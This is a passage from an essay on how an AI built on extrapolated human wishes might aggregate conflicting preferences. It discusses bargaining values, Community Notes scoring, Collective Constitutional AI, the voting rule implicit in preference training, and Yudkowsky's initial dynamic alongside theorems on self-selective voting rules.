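If Bob has no wish to use the machine, it doesn't change the ROSE value, so he has no reason to build one. But if he would enjoy using it, Alice has to compensate him for the lost enjoyment. The amount depends on his pleasure, not her pain, so he would still get 10 even if the machine could do her 2,000 units of harm. This is a considerable improvement over the CoCo value, but it still rewards sincere haters for their hatred, which is what Cederborg objected to.

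The ROSE value is also vulnerable to some conditional threats, although it doesn't give a player more merely for having a weapon. A promise to behave well in return for payment can be hard to distinguish from a threat to behave badly without it, and Diffractor has not found a full solution. If the players can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and the players would have to bargain again over which to use.

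Some researchers try to make failed bargaining less destructive without changing who wins. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs might agree beforehand to replace the damage each threatens with something harmless, but respond to it as seriously as they would to the original threat. The Center considers this approach unusually robust because it doesn't shift bargaining power or require agreement on what is fair. It also warns that AIs or people may make commitments that rule such improvements out. The approach has a more basic limitation in Yudkowsky's example, where people who truly want hell would lose by accepting a harmless substitute, and the 1% would keep their bargaining power.

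One of Diffractor's early, failed attempts to extend the ROSE value to many players shows why a bargaining theory might have to make concessions to hostile parties. In the example, some housemates live with a bomb, which counts as a player and loses one point if it doesn't explode. The formula left the bomb with slightly more than −1. It could get 0 by exploding, so it would have had no reason to accept the deal. Diffractor changed the formula so that all players get at least what they can secure for themselves.

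That requirement makes sense for parties who can walk away and do damage, but it is less clear why it should apply to delegates in an AI's model. The 1% who want hell could create it only if the AI let one of them decide everything. A designer who makes a random dictator the fallback gives them that chance, and the majority must then make concessions to remove it. She might still need to satisfy governments or armies that could stop her from building the AI, but that is a reason to account for their actual power, which a random draw among eight billion people doesn't measure.

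## Trying aggregation rules on real opinions

Companies already apply some of these rules to people's current opinions, though nobody can yet apply them to extrapolated volitions. X uses an agreement threshold to decide which corrections to show beneath posts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has used another such threshold to choose principles for training a model. The usual way of training language models on human preferences also amounts to a voting rule, though the people who use it generally think of it as a statistical method.

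### Community Notes

Community Notes began on Twitter, now X, in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate those notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta has a similar system, also called Community Notes, for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

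Birdwatch originally used a supermajority rule, under which 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful". A large group with one point of view could reach that figure by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule that replaced it. An algorithm fits the following formula to all the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

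*μ* is how generous raters are in general, and *i*(rater) is how generous this rater is compared with the rest. The two *f* terms are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from people's ratings without using their stated politics. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of these terms is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, *i*(note), is the approval that shared viewpoints can't explain. A note qualifies as helpful if this term is at least 0.40.

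Suppose all raters are equally generous and sit at either +1 or −1 on the scale. Apart from a technical adjustment, a note's score is then the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, minus a constant. If ninety raters on one side approve of a note and ten on the other reject it, the note passes the old rule with 90% approval, but its midpoint is only 50%. A note that 80% of each side approves of fails the old rule but has a midpoint of 80%. The new rule gives the two sides equal influence even when one has nine times as many raters.

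The adjustment matters when only one side has rated a note. When fitting the formula, the algorithm penalizes large values of *i* five times as heavily as large values of *f*. In the example, it would attribute five sixths of the raters' extra approval to their viewpoint and one sixth to the note, so one side alone would find it very hard to get a note published.

Twitter tested both rules in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Democrats found the new method's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten points more. But a later survey still found a gap between the parties, even though volunteer raters had agreed on the selected notes. Nearly 80% of Democrats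 considered those notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

The threshold of 0.40 is still in force. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found that 9.4% of notes in data up to June 2026 had the status "helpful". Another 87.1% needed more ratings, and the rest counted as not helpful. The 87.1% includes both notes that divide people and notes that too few people have rated. Until a note qualifies, the post stands uncorrected, which favours whoever wrote it. Twitter's researchers accepted this because they worried more about publishing bad notes than missing good ones.

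A threshold of 0.35 would make some of the unpublished notes eligible. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) uses unpublished notes that score at least 0.35 as a comparison group because they resemble the published ones. Arjmandi-Lari and Stafford's team also compared notes just above and just below 0.40, assuming that only chance separates them, and found that publication had no clear effect on whether first-time authors wrote again.

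People can also try to push a note back below the threshold. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that became "helpful" about three hours after its author proposed it. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked them to rate it as unhelpful, and after about a day it lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but opponents have a good reason to try under this rule, because they don't need to outnumber a note's supporters if they can lower its approval on one side.

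Even when each side has equal influence, some people can have more influence than others. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reruns X's scoring after removing between 10 and 10,000 of the most active raters, and checks which notes keep their status. It concludes that this small group affects the stability of the results. Frequent raters' ratings count toward individual notes and also help determine the scale of viewpoints.

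In the 2022 version, that scale had only one dimension. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second explained little more of their small dataset. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite later research suggesting that the system may work less well on topics that divide people along several dimensions. For example, if religion and economics divide people differently, a note may appeal to both economic camps and still offend one religious camp. An algorithm that measures only the economic division would count that as broad agreement.

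### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used a different rule to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.

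Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They could also propose statements, and contributed 1,127. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. For example, they considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything.

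An algorithm then sorted participants into groups that voted alike. It found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score, which the researchers call its group-aware consensus, was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second that agreed. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723.

At that threshold, a statement qualifies if just over 85% of each group agrees. If one group is unanimous, the other needs 72.3%. Slightly more than a quarter of the smaller group, about a tenth of all participants, can therefore block a statement that everybody else supports. They can do this by voting "pass" as well as by disagreeing, because a pass doesn't count as agreement.

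*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". Every principle in the constitution did have majority support, but the rule is much stricter than majority voting, because neither a bare majority nor the larger group alone could pass a principle.

How much protection a minority gets depends on whether the algorithm puts it in its own group. Suppose the hundred people in the habitat vote on each plan separately, agreeing if they prefer it to the default. If the algorithm sorts them into two groups, the sixty form one and the other forty form the second, because the ten and the thirty both oppose plan A. If it sorts them into three, the ten get their own group.

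| Plan | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: develop all | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 |
| B: develop half | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| C: open to visitors | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

With two groups, plan B passes the threshold of 0.723 despite the ten's objections. With three groups, the ten can veto it.

Adding groups also makes the rule stricter when every group has the same opinion. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. To require the same level of agreement within each group, a designer has to adjust the threshold for the number of groups.

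The 0.723 threshold came from the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not from a view about how much agreement is enough. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and feared that their training method might not work on one of a very different length. They acknowledged that there was no "true" reference point. Lowering the threshold to the median score, 0.70, would have admitted half of the statements. The researchers could also have matched the 58 principles in Anthropic's constitution instead of its 95 ideas, or kept every statement and given the more popular ones more weight in training.

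Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The constitutions shared about half their concepts, though the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in mathematics and language.

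On political questions, the public's model resembled Americans of every political leaning slightly less than the other model did. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial AI, which is different from an AI that shares their views. This difference also matters for extrapolated volition, because a person may want an AI to act in ways she would not.

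The threshold left the most basic disagreement unresolved. One proposed principle was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the researchers excluded both. But a user can still ask the model a question on which the two principles conflict, and it has to respond somehow. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts among the accepted principles. In such cases, the model defaults to whatever behaviour the rest of its training produced, which the participants never voted on.

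### The voting rule inside preference training

Most language models also learn from comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

If everyone had the same preferences, the scores would estimate them, but when people disagree, a single score has to combine their views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains which voting rule this implies.

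The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model. If responses *x* and *y* have rewards *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*), the model predicts that people will prefer *x* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a response whose reward is 2 higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards, the best fit makes each response's average predicted chance of winning equal to its actual average win rate. A higher reward means a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, which is the same ranking the Borda count produces.

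For the habitat, such a reward model would put plan B first. However, many developers replace the individual choices in each comparison with the majority's choice before training it. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, so plan A, the majority winner, would come first. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore determine whether the AI develops half of the habitat or all of it.

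The Borda count's result can also change when someone adds a near-duplicate option, such as plan A with uglier fences, that everyone ranks just below the original.

| Option | Borda points | Head-to-head wins | Borda points with the copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: develop all | 180 | 3 | 280 |
| Copy of A | – | – | 180 |
| B: develop half | 220 | 2 | 260 |
| C: open to visitors | 150 | 1 | 190 |
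| Default: leave alone | 50 | 0 | 90 |

Plan A now beats plan B, although nobody wants the copy and nobody has changed their mind about the other options. All hundred people give A an extra point for beating the copy, while only the forty who prefer B to the copy give B an extra point.

Language models often produce near-duplicates because they can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. The number of versions of each answer in the training data may then affect which answer gets the highest reward. One solution is to give less weight to responses that are similar to many others. Halpern and colleagues point out that this requires a measure of how similar two responses are, so the designer has to decide which differences matter.

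Preference training can even violate unanimity. If the Bradley–Terry method could give each response any score, it would always rank one response above another when everyone prefers the first. But a real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. For example, a crude model that can detect only length will learn to reward length if people usually prefer longer answers. It will then rank a rambling answer above a concise one even when everyone prefers the concise one. Real reward models are far more sophisticated, but researchers have proved that the failure can also occur in richer models than this one.

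Comparisons show little about how strongly people care. If people split evenly between two responses, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may form two camps that each consider the other's choice terrible. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish these cases. The time someone takes to decide may also help.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a majority comparison, instead of giving each response a single score. In the valley, where majority preferences form a cycle, it would choose the forest, the lake and the town with equal probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when people's choices closely follow their preferences, no rule based on the same anonymous comparisons has a better worst-case guarantee for total welfare. But in the habitat it would choose plan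 A for certain, because A beats every alternative, so even this guarantee does not prevent the disaster for the ten.

The final stage of training can further reduce a minority's influence. Developers choose how strongly the language model should pursue high rewards, which Halpern and colleagues represent with a number *β*. If response *x* earns half a point more reward than response *y*, training multiplies the odds of *x* over *y* by *e*^(0.5*β*), which is about 1.6 at *β* = 1 and about 148 at *β* = 10. A response that raters narrowly preferred can therefore become nearly the only one that users see.

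One alternative is to train several reward models for people with different preferences. The AI could then show a range of answers, choose among them at random, or use the one that best matches each user. This works well when users can have different answers, as with advice on writing a poem, but it doesn't help when one decision applies to everybody, as in the habitat.

### From actual opinions to idealized ones

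The arithmetic of a voting rule is the same whether the votes come from living people or from an AI's model of idealized ones. A designer can therefore use real data to test how large a minority must be to block a proposal, whether near-duplicates change the winner, and whether a few very active participants have too much influence. A rule that fails such a test is unlikely to become safe just because the voters are wiser.

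How idealized people would divide is a separate question. In the Collective Constitutional AI exercise, agreement with the typical statement exceeded disagreement by about 75 percentage points. But many of the statements were requests for honesty, politeness or clear answers, which few people oppose. Participants divided when they had to choose between liberty and the common good, and an AI with power over the whole future would face many more such choices.

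The stakes were also low. Someone who loses a vote about how a chatbot should behave can use another chatbot, and someone who dislikes a note can ignore it. None of the participants stood to lose what the ten would lose from plan A, so the results don't show whether a threshold of 0.723 would protect people in that position, or whether they would accept the outcome.

More information and time could change the groups, just as they changed the majority winner on most issues in the Deliberative Polls. AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine, which try to help groups find shared positions, may also change people's opinions before anyone combines them. Two groups that disagree today might merge after learning the same facts, or one group might split over a question its members had never considered. A designer who protects today's groups could therefore preserve divisions that would disappear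 on reflection and miss new ones that would form.

Researchers could sort the same people into groups before and after deliberation and compare the results. If the groups kept merging as people learned more, that would be modest evidence for Yudkowsky's hope that idealized wishes converge. But extrapolation may also involve changes in character and far more time than any participant has, and an early trend toward agreement might not continue.

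## Letting the idealized people choose the rule

A designer who can't settle on an aggregation rule could leave the choice to the people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. She would supply a starting procedure, and they would use it to choose the final rule. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004. The advantage is that the designer doesn't have to choose correctly among majority voting, vetoes and bargaining. But the starting procedure may determine which rule they choose.

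### A procedure that can replace itself

The first procedure the AI runs, which Yudkowsky called the initial dynamic, is meant to find out what people would want the AI to run instead. They might want a better method of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, a legislature, or no AI at all. He thought programmers should try to get the first procedure right but didn't have to fully succeed, as long as it could answer very complex questions about what people want. They still have to specify it, because the AI needs a precise method for asking the first question.

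Yudkowsky originally presented his coherence rules as part of this procedure, but within two days he decided that he had confused a way of choosing a future with a future that would be pleasant to live in. Rules that demand broad agreement may suit a pleasant future, but they get in the way when people try to choose better rules. If people can abolish compromise only by compromising, those who favour it can keep it almost indefinitely. Yudkowsky wanted compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules. He therefore moved the coherence rules out of the initial dynamic, and would let them back in only if they didn't obstruct improvements.

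The habitat's coherence score illustrates his worry. With opposition weighted five times and a threshold of 150, the AI leaves the habitat alone. Suppose someone proposes replacing the score with a unanimity rule, which would open the habitat to visitors. All hundred people would gain from the change, but their support adds up to only 110 points, so the AI keeps the score.

Removing the coherence rules doesn't settle how people choose a successor. Yudkowsky didn't fully specify this, though he assumed a majority vote at several points. For example, he thought extrapolated humanity might decide to give wiser and kinder people more influence, an idea he strongly disliked. A majority would then have to decide how to judge wisdom and kindness.

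Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid the circularity of defining wisdom as whatever people would call wisdom if they were already wiser by that same definition. The AI can instead work out how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, extrapolate them toward that definition, and then repeat the process. This may eventually produce a stable answer, but the answer can depend on the initial dynamic. Yudkowsky accepted that different initial dynamics might lead to different stable procedures, each the best by its own standard, as long as people ended up somewhere good.

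### Three rules that people would keep

In the habitat, starting from untouched land, majority rule selects plan A (develop all), a two-thirds rule selects plan B (develop half), and a unanimity rule selects plan C (open to visitors). If the hundred people judge each rule only by the plan it selects, they will vote on rules the same way they would vote on plans.

| Rule in force | Votes needed to replace it | Votes for majority (A) | Votes for two thirds (B) | Votes for unanimity (C) |
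|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority | 51 | – | 40 | 40 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 60 | – | 10 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 60 | 90 | – |

No replacement rule gets enough votes. Majority rule stays because sixty people prefer plan A to anything else, and the two-thirds rule stays because those sixty are seven votes short of replacing it. Under unanimity, the ten block both alternatives. What happens to the habitat therefore depends on the designer's starting rule, even though the hundred people could choose any of the three rules and knew exactly what each would do.

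Other starting procedures do no better at removing her influence. If the AI picks one person at random to choose the rule, that person chooses the rule that leads to their favourite plan, so each plan has the same chance as if the person had chosen a plan directly. If the AI adds up everyone's scores for the rules, it selects a rule that leads to plan B, the same plan it would have selected by adding up the scores for the plans.

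Yudkowsky thought that programmers whose first procedure failed might try two more, but that trying many until they found one they liked would be gerrymandering. He put the influence of three tries at 1.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of three. In the habitat, even three tries are enough to obtain any of the three plans.

### Rules for changing the rule

A society can use one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, define a constitution as this pair of rules. In their model, each person has some probability of favouring reform over the status quo and prefers the constitution she expects to serve her better. The main rules they study count every voter equally and range from simple majority to unanimity. A constitution is self-stable if, under its own rules, society would not vote to change it. Barberà and Jackson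 argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure.

Separating the two rules changes the results in the habitat.

| Rule for choosing a plan | Most votes for any replacement | People keep it if an amendment takes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority (A) | 40 | 41 votes or more |
| Two thirds (B) | 60 | 61 votes or more |
| Unanimity (C) | 90 | 91 votes or more |

If amendments require 51 votes, people end up with majority rule and plan A whichever rule they start with. If amendments require 67, people who start with unanimity move to the two-thirds rule, while those who start with majority rule or the two-thirds rule keep it. If amendments require all 100 votes, people keep whichever rule they start with.

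Requiring unanimity for amendments always makes some constitution self-stable. The ordinary rule stays in place if even one person prefers it to every alternative, because she will block any change. This kind of stability is poor evidence that a rule is good, since one person's preference would protect a terrible rule too.

The amendment rule has mattered in real votes. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) describes a 1918 referendum in which 66.8% of Swiss voters chose proportional representation. New Zealanders also replaced their voting system in 1993, but with less than 54% of the vote. Under a two-thirds requirement, the Swiss reform would have barely passed and New Zealand's would have failed.

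Someone also has to choose the amendment rule. If people vote on it, they need a further rule for that vote, and so on. Baum observes that a procedure can allow changes to whose views count and how they are combined, but that its initial set-up determines how those changes are made. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers cannot simply "let the AI figure it out."

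This kind of regress can end when people reach a rule that they would choose again by applying it. In the habitat, all three rules meet that test, so people would keep whichever rule the designer starts with.

### Which rules would people always keep?

Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, set a stricter test. A rule is universally self-selective if people using it to choose from any finite list of rules that includes it would choose it, whatever their preferences. As in the habitat, people judge rules by the options they select. Koray showed that, among rules that treat all options alike and select an option whenever everybody ranks it first, only dictatorships pass.

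The Borda count shows how other rules can fail to choose themselves. In the habitat it selects plan B, but A beats B when they are the only two options. People who use the Borda count to choose between itself and majority rule therefore abandon it. But if the list also includes the unanimity rule, they keep it, because the Borda count gets 130 points, majority rule 120 and unanimity 50. The result depends on which other rules are on the list.

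A universally self-selective rule can't depend on the list in this way. Koray proved that it must satisfy Arrow's condition that the order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. By Arrow's theorem, the rule must then be dictatorial.

People might vote for a dictator in the valley, where majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose they have majority rule with some way of breaking the cycle, and it selects the forest. Bob and Cara both prefer the town, which is Cara's favourite, so they would outvote Ann if someone proposed letting Cara decide everything. If the rule had selected the lake or the town, two people would likewise have gained by handing power to one of them. Once someone is dictator, she has no reason to give up the position.

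Koray's test allows any number of alternative rules, whereas countries usually vote on one replacement at a time. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that the result is the same either way for rules that treat all options alike. But if people's preferences always produce an option that beats every other head to head, majority rule is self-selective, and it is the only such rule that treats voters alike and options alike and respects a unanimous first choice.

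Plan A is such an option, which explains why people in the habitat keep majority rule. Koray's theorem doesn't imply that they should drop the two-thirds and unanimity rules. As Gafni (2025) points out in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, quotas above one half favour the status quo, so they don't treat options alike and the theorem doesn't cover them. A designer can escape the theorem by favouring whatever is already in place, but people may then keep whichever rule she gives them.

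Researchers have found other ways around the problem, including assuming single-peaked preferences and limiting which rival rules people may consider. Such limits give more influence to whoever decides which rules are allowed.

### Voting away other people's votes

People can also change who has a vote. Gafni studied a society that expects many yes-or-no decisions, in which each person wants to get her way as often as possible. In one version, each person is equally likely to be on either side of a decision, independently of everyone else. Under majority rule, each of a hundred voters would get her way 54% of the time. If only 51 of them could vote, those 51 would get their way 55.6% of the time and everyone else only 50%. The 51 therefore have a reason to exclude the others and enough votes to do it. A majority of the remaining voters can then do the same.

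| People with a vote | How often each voter gets her way |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 54.0% |
| 51 | 55.6% |
| 26 | 57.7% |
| 14 | 60.5% |
| 8 | 63.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% |
| 3 | 75.0% |

With three voters left, two of them might vote for a rule under which either can approve any proposal alone, since each would still get her way 75% of the time and is therefore indifferent to the change. Either one could then propose her own dictatorship and approve it. Gafni proves more generally that if indifferent people may vote either way, only dictatorship is stable in this version, and a series of changes can lead from any other rule to dictatorship. If indifferent people always vote to keep the existing rule, some less extreme rules are also stable.

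Majority rule looks much safer if nobody can lose her vote or have it count for less. In this example, everyone then does at least as well under a bare majority as under any higher quota. This strengthens the case for including in the first procedure a right to keep one's vote in the next round, whatever the majority decides. The right would also have to protect each vote's weight, or the 51 could leave everyone else with one vote and give themselves a thousand each.

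Gafni's model assumes that people can change the rules only through the rules, with no strikes or revolutions. This fits people whose wishes an AI has modelled, since they can't use force against it. It is also realistic for decentralized autonomous organizations, groups that govern themselves by votes under rules written into blockchain software. Gafni cites research showing that in four large ones, the top three or four holders of voting tokens could decide almost every vote if they agreed. Unlike those tokens, however, an extrapolated volition couldn't be bought.

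The model's voters are short-sighted, though. Idealized people would presumably foresee that shrinking the electorate to three would exclude 48 of the original 51, so they might refuse the first step or stop at some larger group.

People may also care about making correct decisions, which favours a large electorate because many voters can pool their judgment. Gafni finds that the stable ruling group gets smaller as individuals become better judges. CEV is supposed to make people better judges, so it may weaken this reason for consulting everyone.

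### If people don't know whom a rule will favour

People may agree on a rule if they don't know how it will affect them. Suppose nobody in the habitat knows which group she belongs to, and each person judges a rule by the average score it gives the hundred people. Majority rule averages 0.1 points, the two-thirds rule 2.2 and unanimity 1.1. All hundred would choose the two-thirds rule, so it would be adopted even if changing the rule required unanimity.

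The electorate also wouldn't shrink if people didn't know who would be among the 51 voters. Each would expect to get her way 52.9% of the time, less than the 54% she already gets.

They would also need similar attitudes to risk. Someone who considers only the worst possible result would prefer unanimity, which guarantees her a point, to the two-thirds rule, under which she might lose two. A group that included both people like her and people who prefer the two-thirds rule would agree to drop majority rule but not on what should replace it.

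This escape is most plausible when a rule will govern many unforeseeable decisions. The Treaty of Lisbon moved many areas of European Union policy from unanimity to a qualified majority, and every member state had to ratify it. Gafni quotes an EU law textbook that says a government might give up its own veto because other governments' vetoes can block changes it wants, as they did when Britain's Conservatives sought freer markets.

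It is less plausible for CEV's idealized people, who know more than anyone alive and may be making one enormous choice. A designer could hide information from them, but the result depends on what she hides. If the hundred people knew the three groups' scores but not their sizes, and thought themselves equally likely to be in any group, the two-thirds and unanimity rules would tie at an expected 1.33 points each.

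### If people care about the procedure

Both Koray's theorem and the habitat test assume that people care about rules only for their results. People may also want a fair procedure for its own sake. Some of the men who voted for women's suffrage may have thought it unjust to exclude women, regardless of how women would vote.

Suppose all hundred people consider the two-thirds rule the fairest, and each values having it at 5 points. Starting from majority rule, each of the sixty loses 2 points by getting plan B instead of A, but gains 5 from the fairer procedure. Starting from unanimity, each of the ten loses 4 points by getting plan B instead of C, but also gains 5. Everyone therefore supports the two-thirds rule from either starting point. If fairness were worth only 3 points, everyone would still agree to give up majority rule, but the ten would refuse to give up unanimity.

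A shared sense of fairness can therefore make the starting rule unimportant if people value fairness more than what they stand to lose. This condition is hard to meet when the stakes are high. To give up unanimity for majority rule, each of the ten would have to value majority rule's fairness at more than 22 points.

People also have to agree on what is fair. Rovner, the libertarian who questioned Yudkowsky, would probably not have found majority rule fairer after losing a vote about his own life. If half of humanity thinks majorities should decide and half thinks individuals should have vetoes, the starting rule has to settle that disagreement too. Nobody knows whether idealization would bring the two sides closer together.

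### Looking for a rule that many starting points reach

Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might survey the possible initial dynamics and the stable procedures they lead to. It could then check whether one stood out as best, perhaps by extrapolating what humane philosophers would think of them.

This works well if most reasonable starting points lead to the same outcome. If plan A were impossible, any quota from 51 to 90 votes would lead to plan B, so a designer would have little reason to worry about which quota to use. With plan A available, most quotas still lead to plan B, but that counts in favour of B only if every quota deserves equal weight. A designer could make plan A look like the usual outcome by adding Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and dozens of their variants to the survey.

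A rule that can be reached from every starting point may still be a bad one. In Gafni's version with indifferent voters, that rule is dictatorship. The AI therefore has to judge the rules themselves as well as count the paths to them, and someone has to decide whose judgment it uses. Even choosing humane philosophers is open to an objection from Yudkowsky, who warned that programmers who defined wisdom and told an AI to find wise leaders would be taking over the world by proxy.

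He was stricter about searching for a procedure that produces a coherent answer. He would allow the AI to vary how far it extrapolates people and to try two orders of evaluation, but it should look only for coherence, accept an adequate result rather than seek the best one, and leave a Last Judge to check the outcome. These limits make it harder for programmers to search until they get the future they want. They don't help in the habitat, where each of the three rules already gives a definite answer.

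If a designer tried all three and got three different plans, she would learn that the hundred people's wishes don't settle the matter unless she supplies a rule. Yudkowsky advised letting the attempt fail when humanity wants nothing coherent. Doing that here would leave the land alone, even though all hundred people would rather open it to visitors.

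## Is choosing the rule a political decision?

When people's idealized wishes do not select a rule, the designer has to supply one. Critics may call her choice political, and they could mean any of three things:

- It rests on values that reasonable people dispute.
- It gives some people more power over the outcome and others less.
- It needs authorization from the people it will affect.

A choice can be political in one of these ways without the others. A clerk who corrects a mistake in a vote count may change who wins, but nobody disputes that the count should be accurate. A chess club that elects its president by majority vote has taken a position on what is fair and given some members an advantage. The club still doesn't need the public's permission, because the result hardly affects outsiders and members who dislike it can leave.

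Suppose the designer replaces majority rule with a two-thirds rule before any development begins. The outcome changes from plan A (develop all of the habitat) to plan B (develop half). Each of the sixty loses 2 points, each of the thirty gains 5, and each of the ten gains 18. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is better, and the sixty can no longer impose their favourite plan. The designer's choice therefore rests on disputed values and shifts power. It is harder to say whether she needs anyone's permission to make it.

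### Why designers cannot abstain

Baum considers three reasons for building an AI that follows society's combined views: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, a crowd may judge better than one person, and designers may prefer not to think about ethics. The claim that a crowd judges better needs a standard for what counts as a better result. If that standard is whatever the crowd thinks, the claim is circular, and if it is anything else, the designer has already adopted an ethical view of her own.

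Baum argues that designers cannot avoid choosing, because society has many possible combined views, depending on whose views count (standing), how the AI identifies them (measurement), and how it combines them (aggregation). The designer has to settle all three at the start, even if people can revise the answers later.

Standing can matter even in ordinary products. A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers gives them a say but gives none to the people who breathe its exhaust. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming.

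Standing for AIs is harder because they can copy themselves. If one of the ten people in the habitat were an AI and made 81 copies of itself, each with a vote, plan C would beat every other outcome head-to-head. The designer could deny AIs a vote, but Baum compares this to apartheid in South Africa if the only reason is that they would outvote everyone else. The designer could instead make all the copies share one vote, but would then have to decide when two copies have become different enough to count as two voters.

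Measurement can change the result just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated people's discount rates, the rates at which gains lose value to them the further off they are. The estimates ranged from minus 6% to infinity. At an annual rate of minus 6%, a gain a century from now counts about 490 times as much as the same gain today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. The studies covered different things, such as money and health, but much of the variation seems to come from the methods.

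Extrapolation might reduce this variation, since some people would change their answers after noticing they had contradicted themselves. But the designer also has to choose a method of extrapolation. Yudkowsky wanted to model people growing up together, partly because he thought social forces would make them nicer. Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that philosophers working largely alone produced much of the best moral thought.

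Baum also doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum sees this as a case where common sense was better than reflection. He assumes that Benatar is wrong, which is the point in dispute, but a designer who trusts reflection over common sense also takes a side.

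Ignoring aggregation doesn't avoid the problem either, because a system can have an aggregation rule that nobody deliberately chose. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a persistent few soon taught it to be obscene. As Baum notes, nothing suggests that Microsoft meant Tay to learn ethics this way. But Tay's design still aggregated users' views, by giving more influence to those who talked to it more.

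Baum concludes that the difference between following society's views and programming in an ethical theory may be insignificant. For example, an AI that gives future generations a vote and a utilitarian AI that counts their welfare might both make a car drive efficiently. But only the first AI would change its behavior if people changed their minds. Baum accepts that following society's views reduces how much designers impose their own, though how large that reduction is remains an open question.

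### Imposing less

Yudkowsky conceded that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, but he denied that this makes every choice equally selfish, and wrote that "there is no need to be a jerk about it." He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks fairness means that Dennis should own the world. Nobody else has a reason to accept this, because they could just as easily substitute their own name. Yudkowsky therefore proposed deleting an adviser's name from any advice about the AI before considering it.

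This test excludes Dennis but leaves most of the rules in dispute, because a person can usually find a general principle that happens to favour her. The sixty can recommend majority rule, and the ten can recommend unanimity, without naming anybody.

A commenter on Arbital's CEV page raises a related problem. He imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to treat people decently. He could divide all resources equally among the living or leave everything as it is. People could justifiably object to either, so wanting to be fair doesn't tell him what to do.

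Still, a rule can limit the designer a great deal. By Yudkowsky's measure of influence in bits, a designer who could pick any of the four outcomes for the habitat would have two bits. If she has to respect unanimous preferences, she can't leave the land alone, and the three remaining plans give her about 1.6 bits. The reduction can be much larger when there are more outcomes. Someone who could choose among 10²⁰ futures would have about 66 bits, and a requirement that left only three of them would reduce that to about 1.6.

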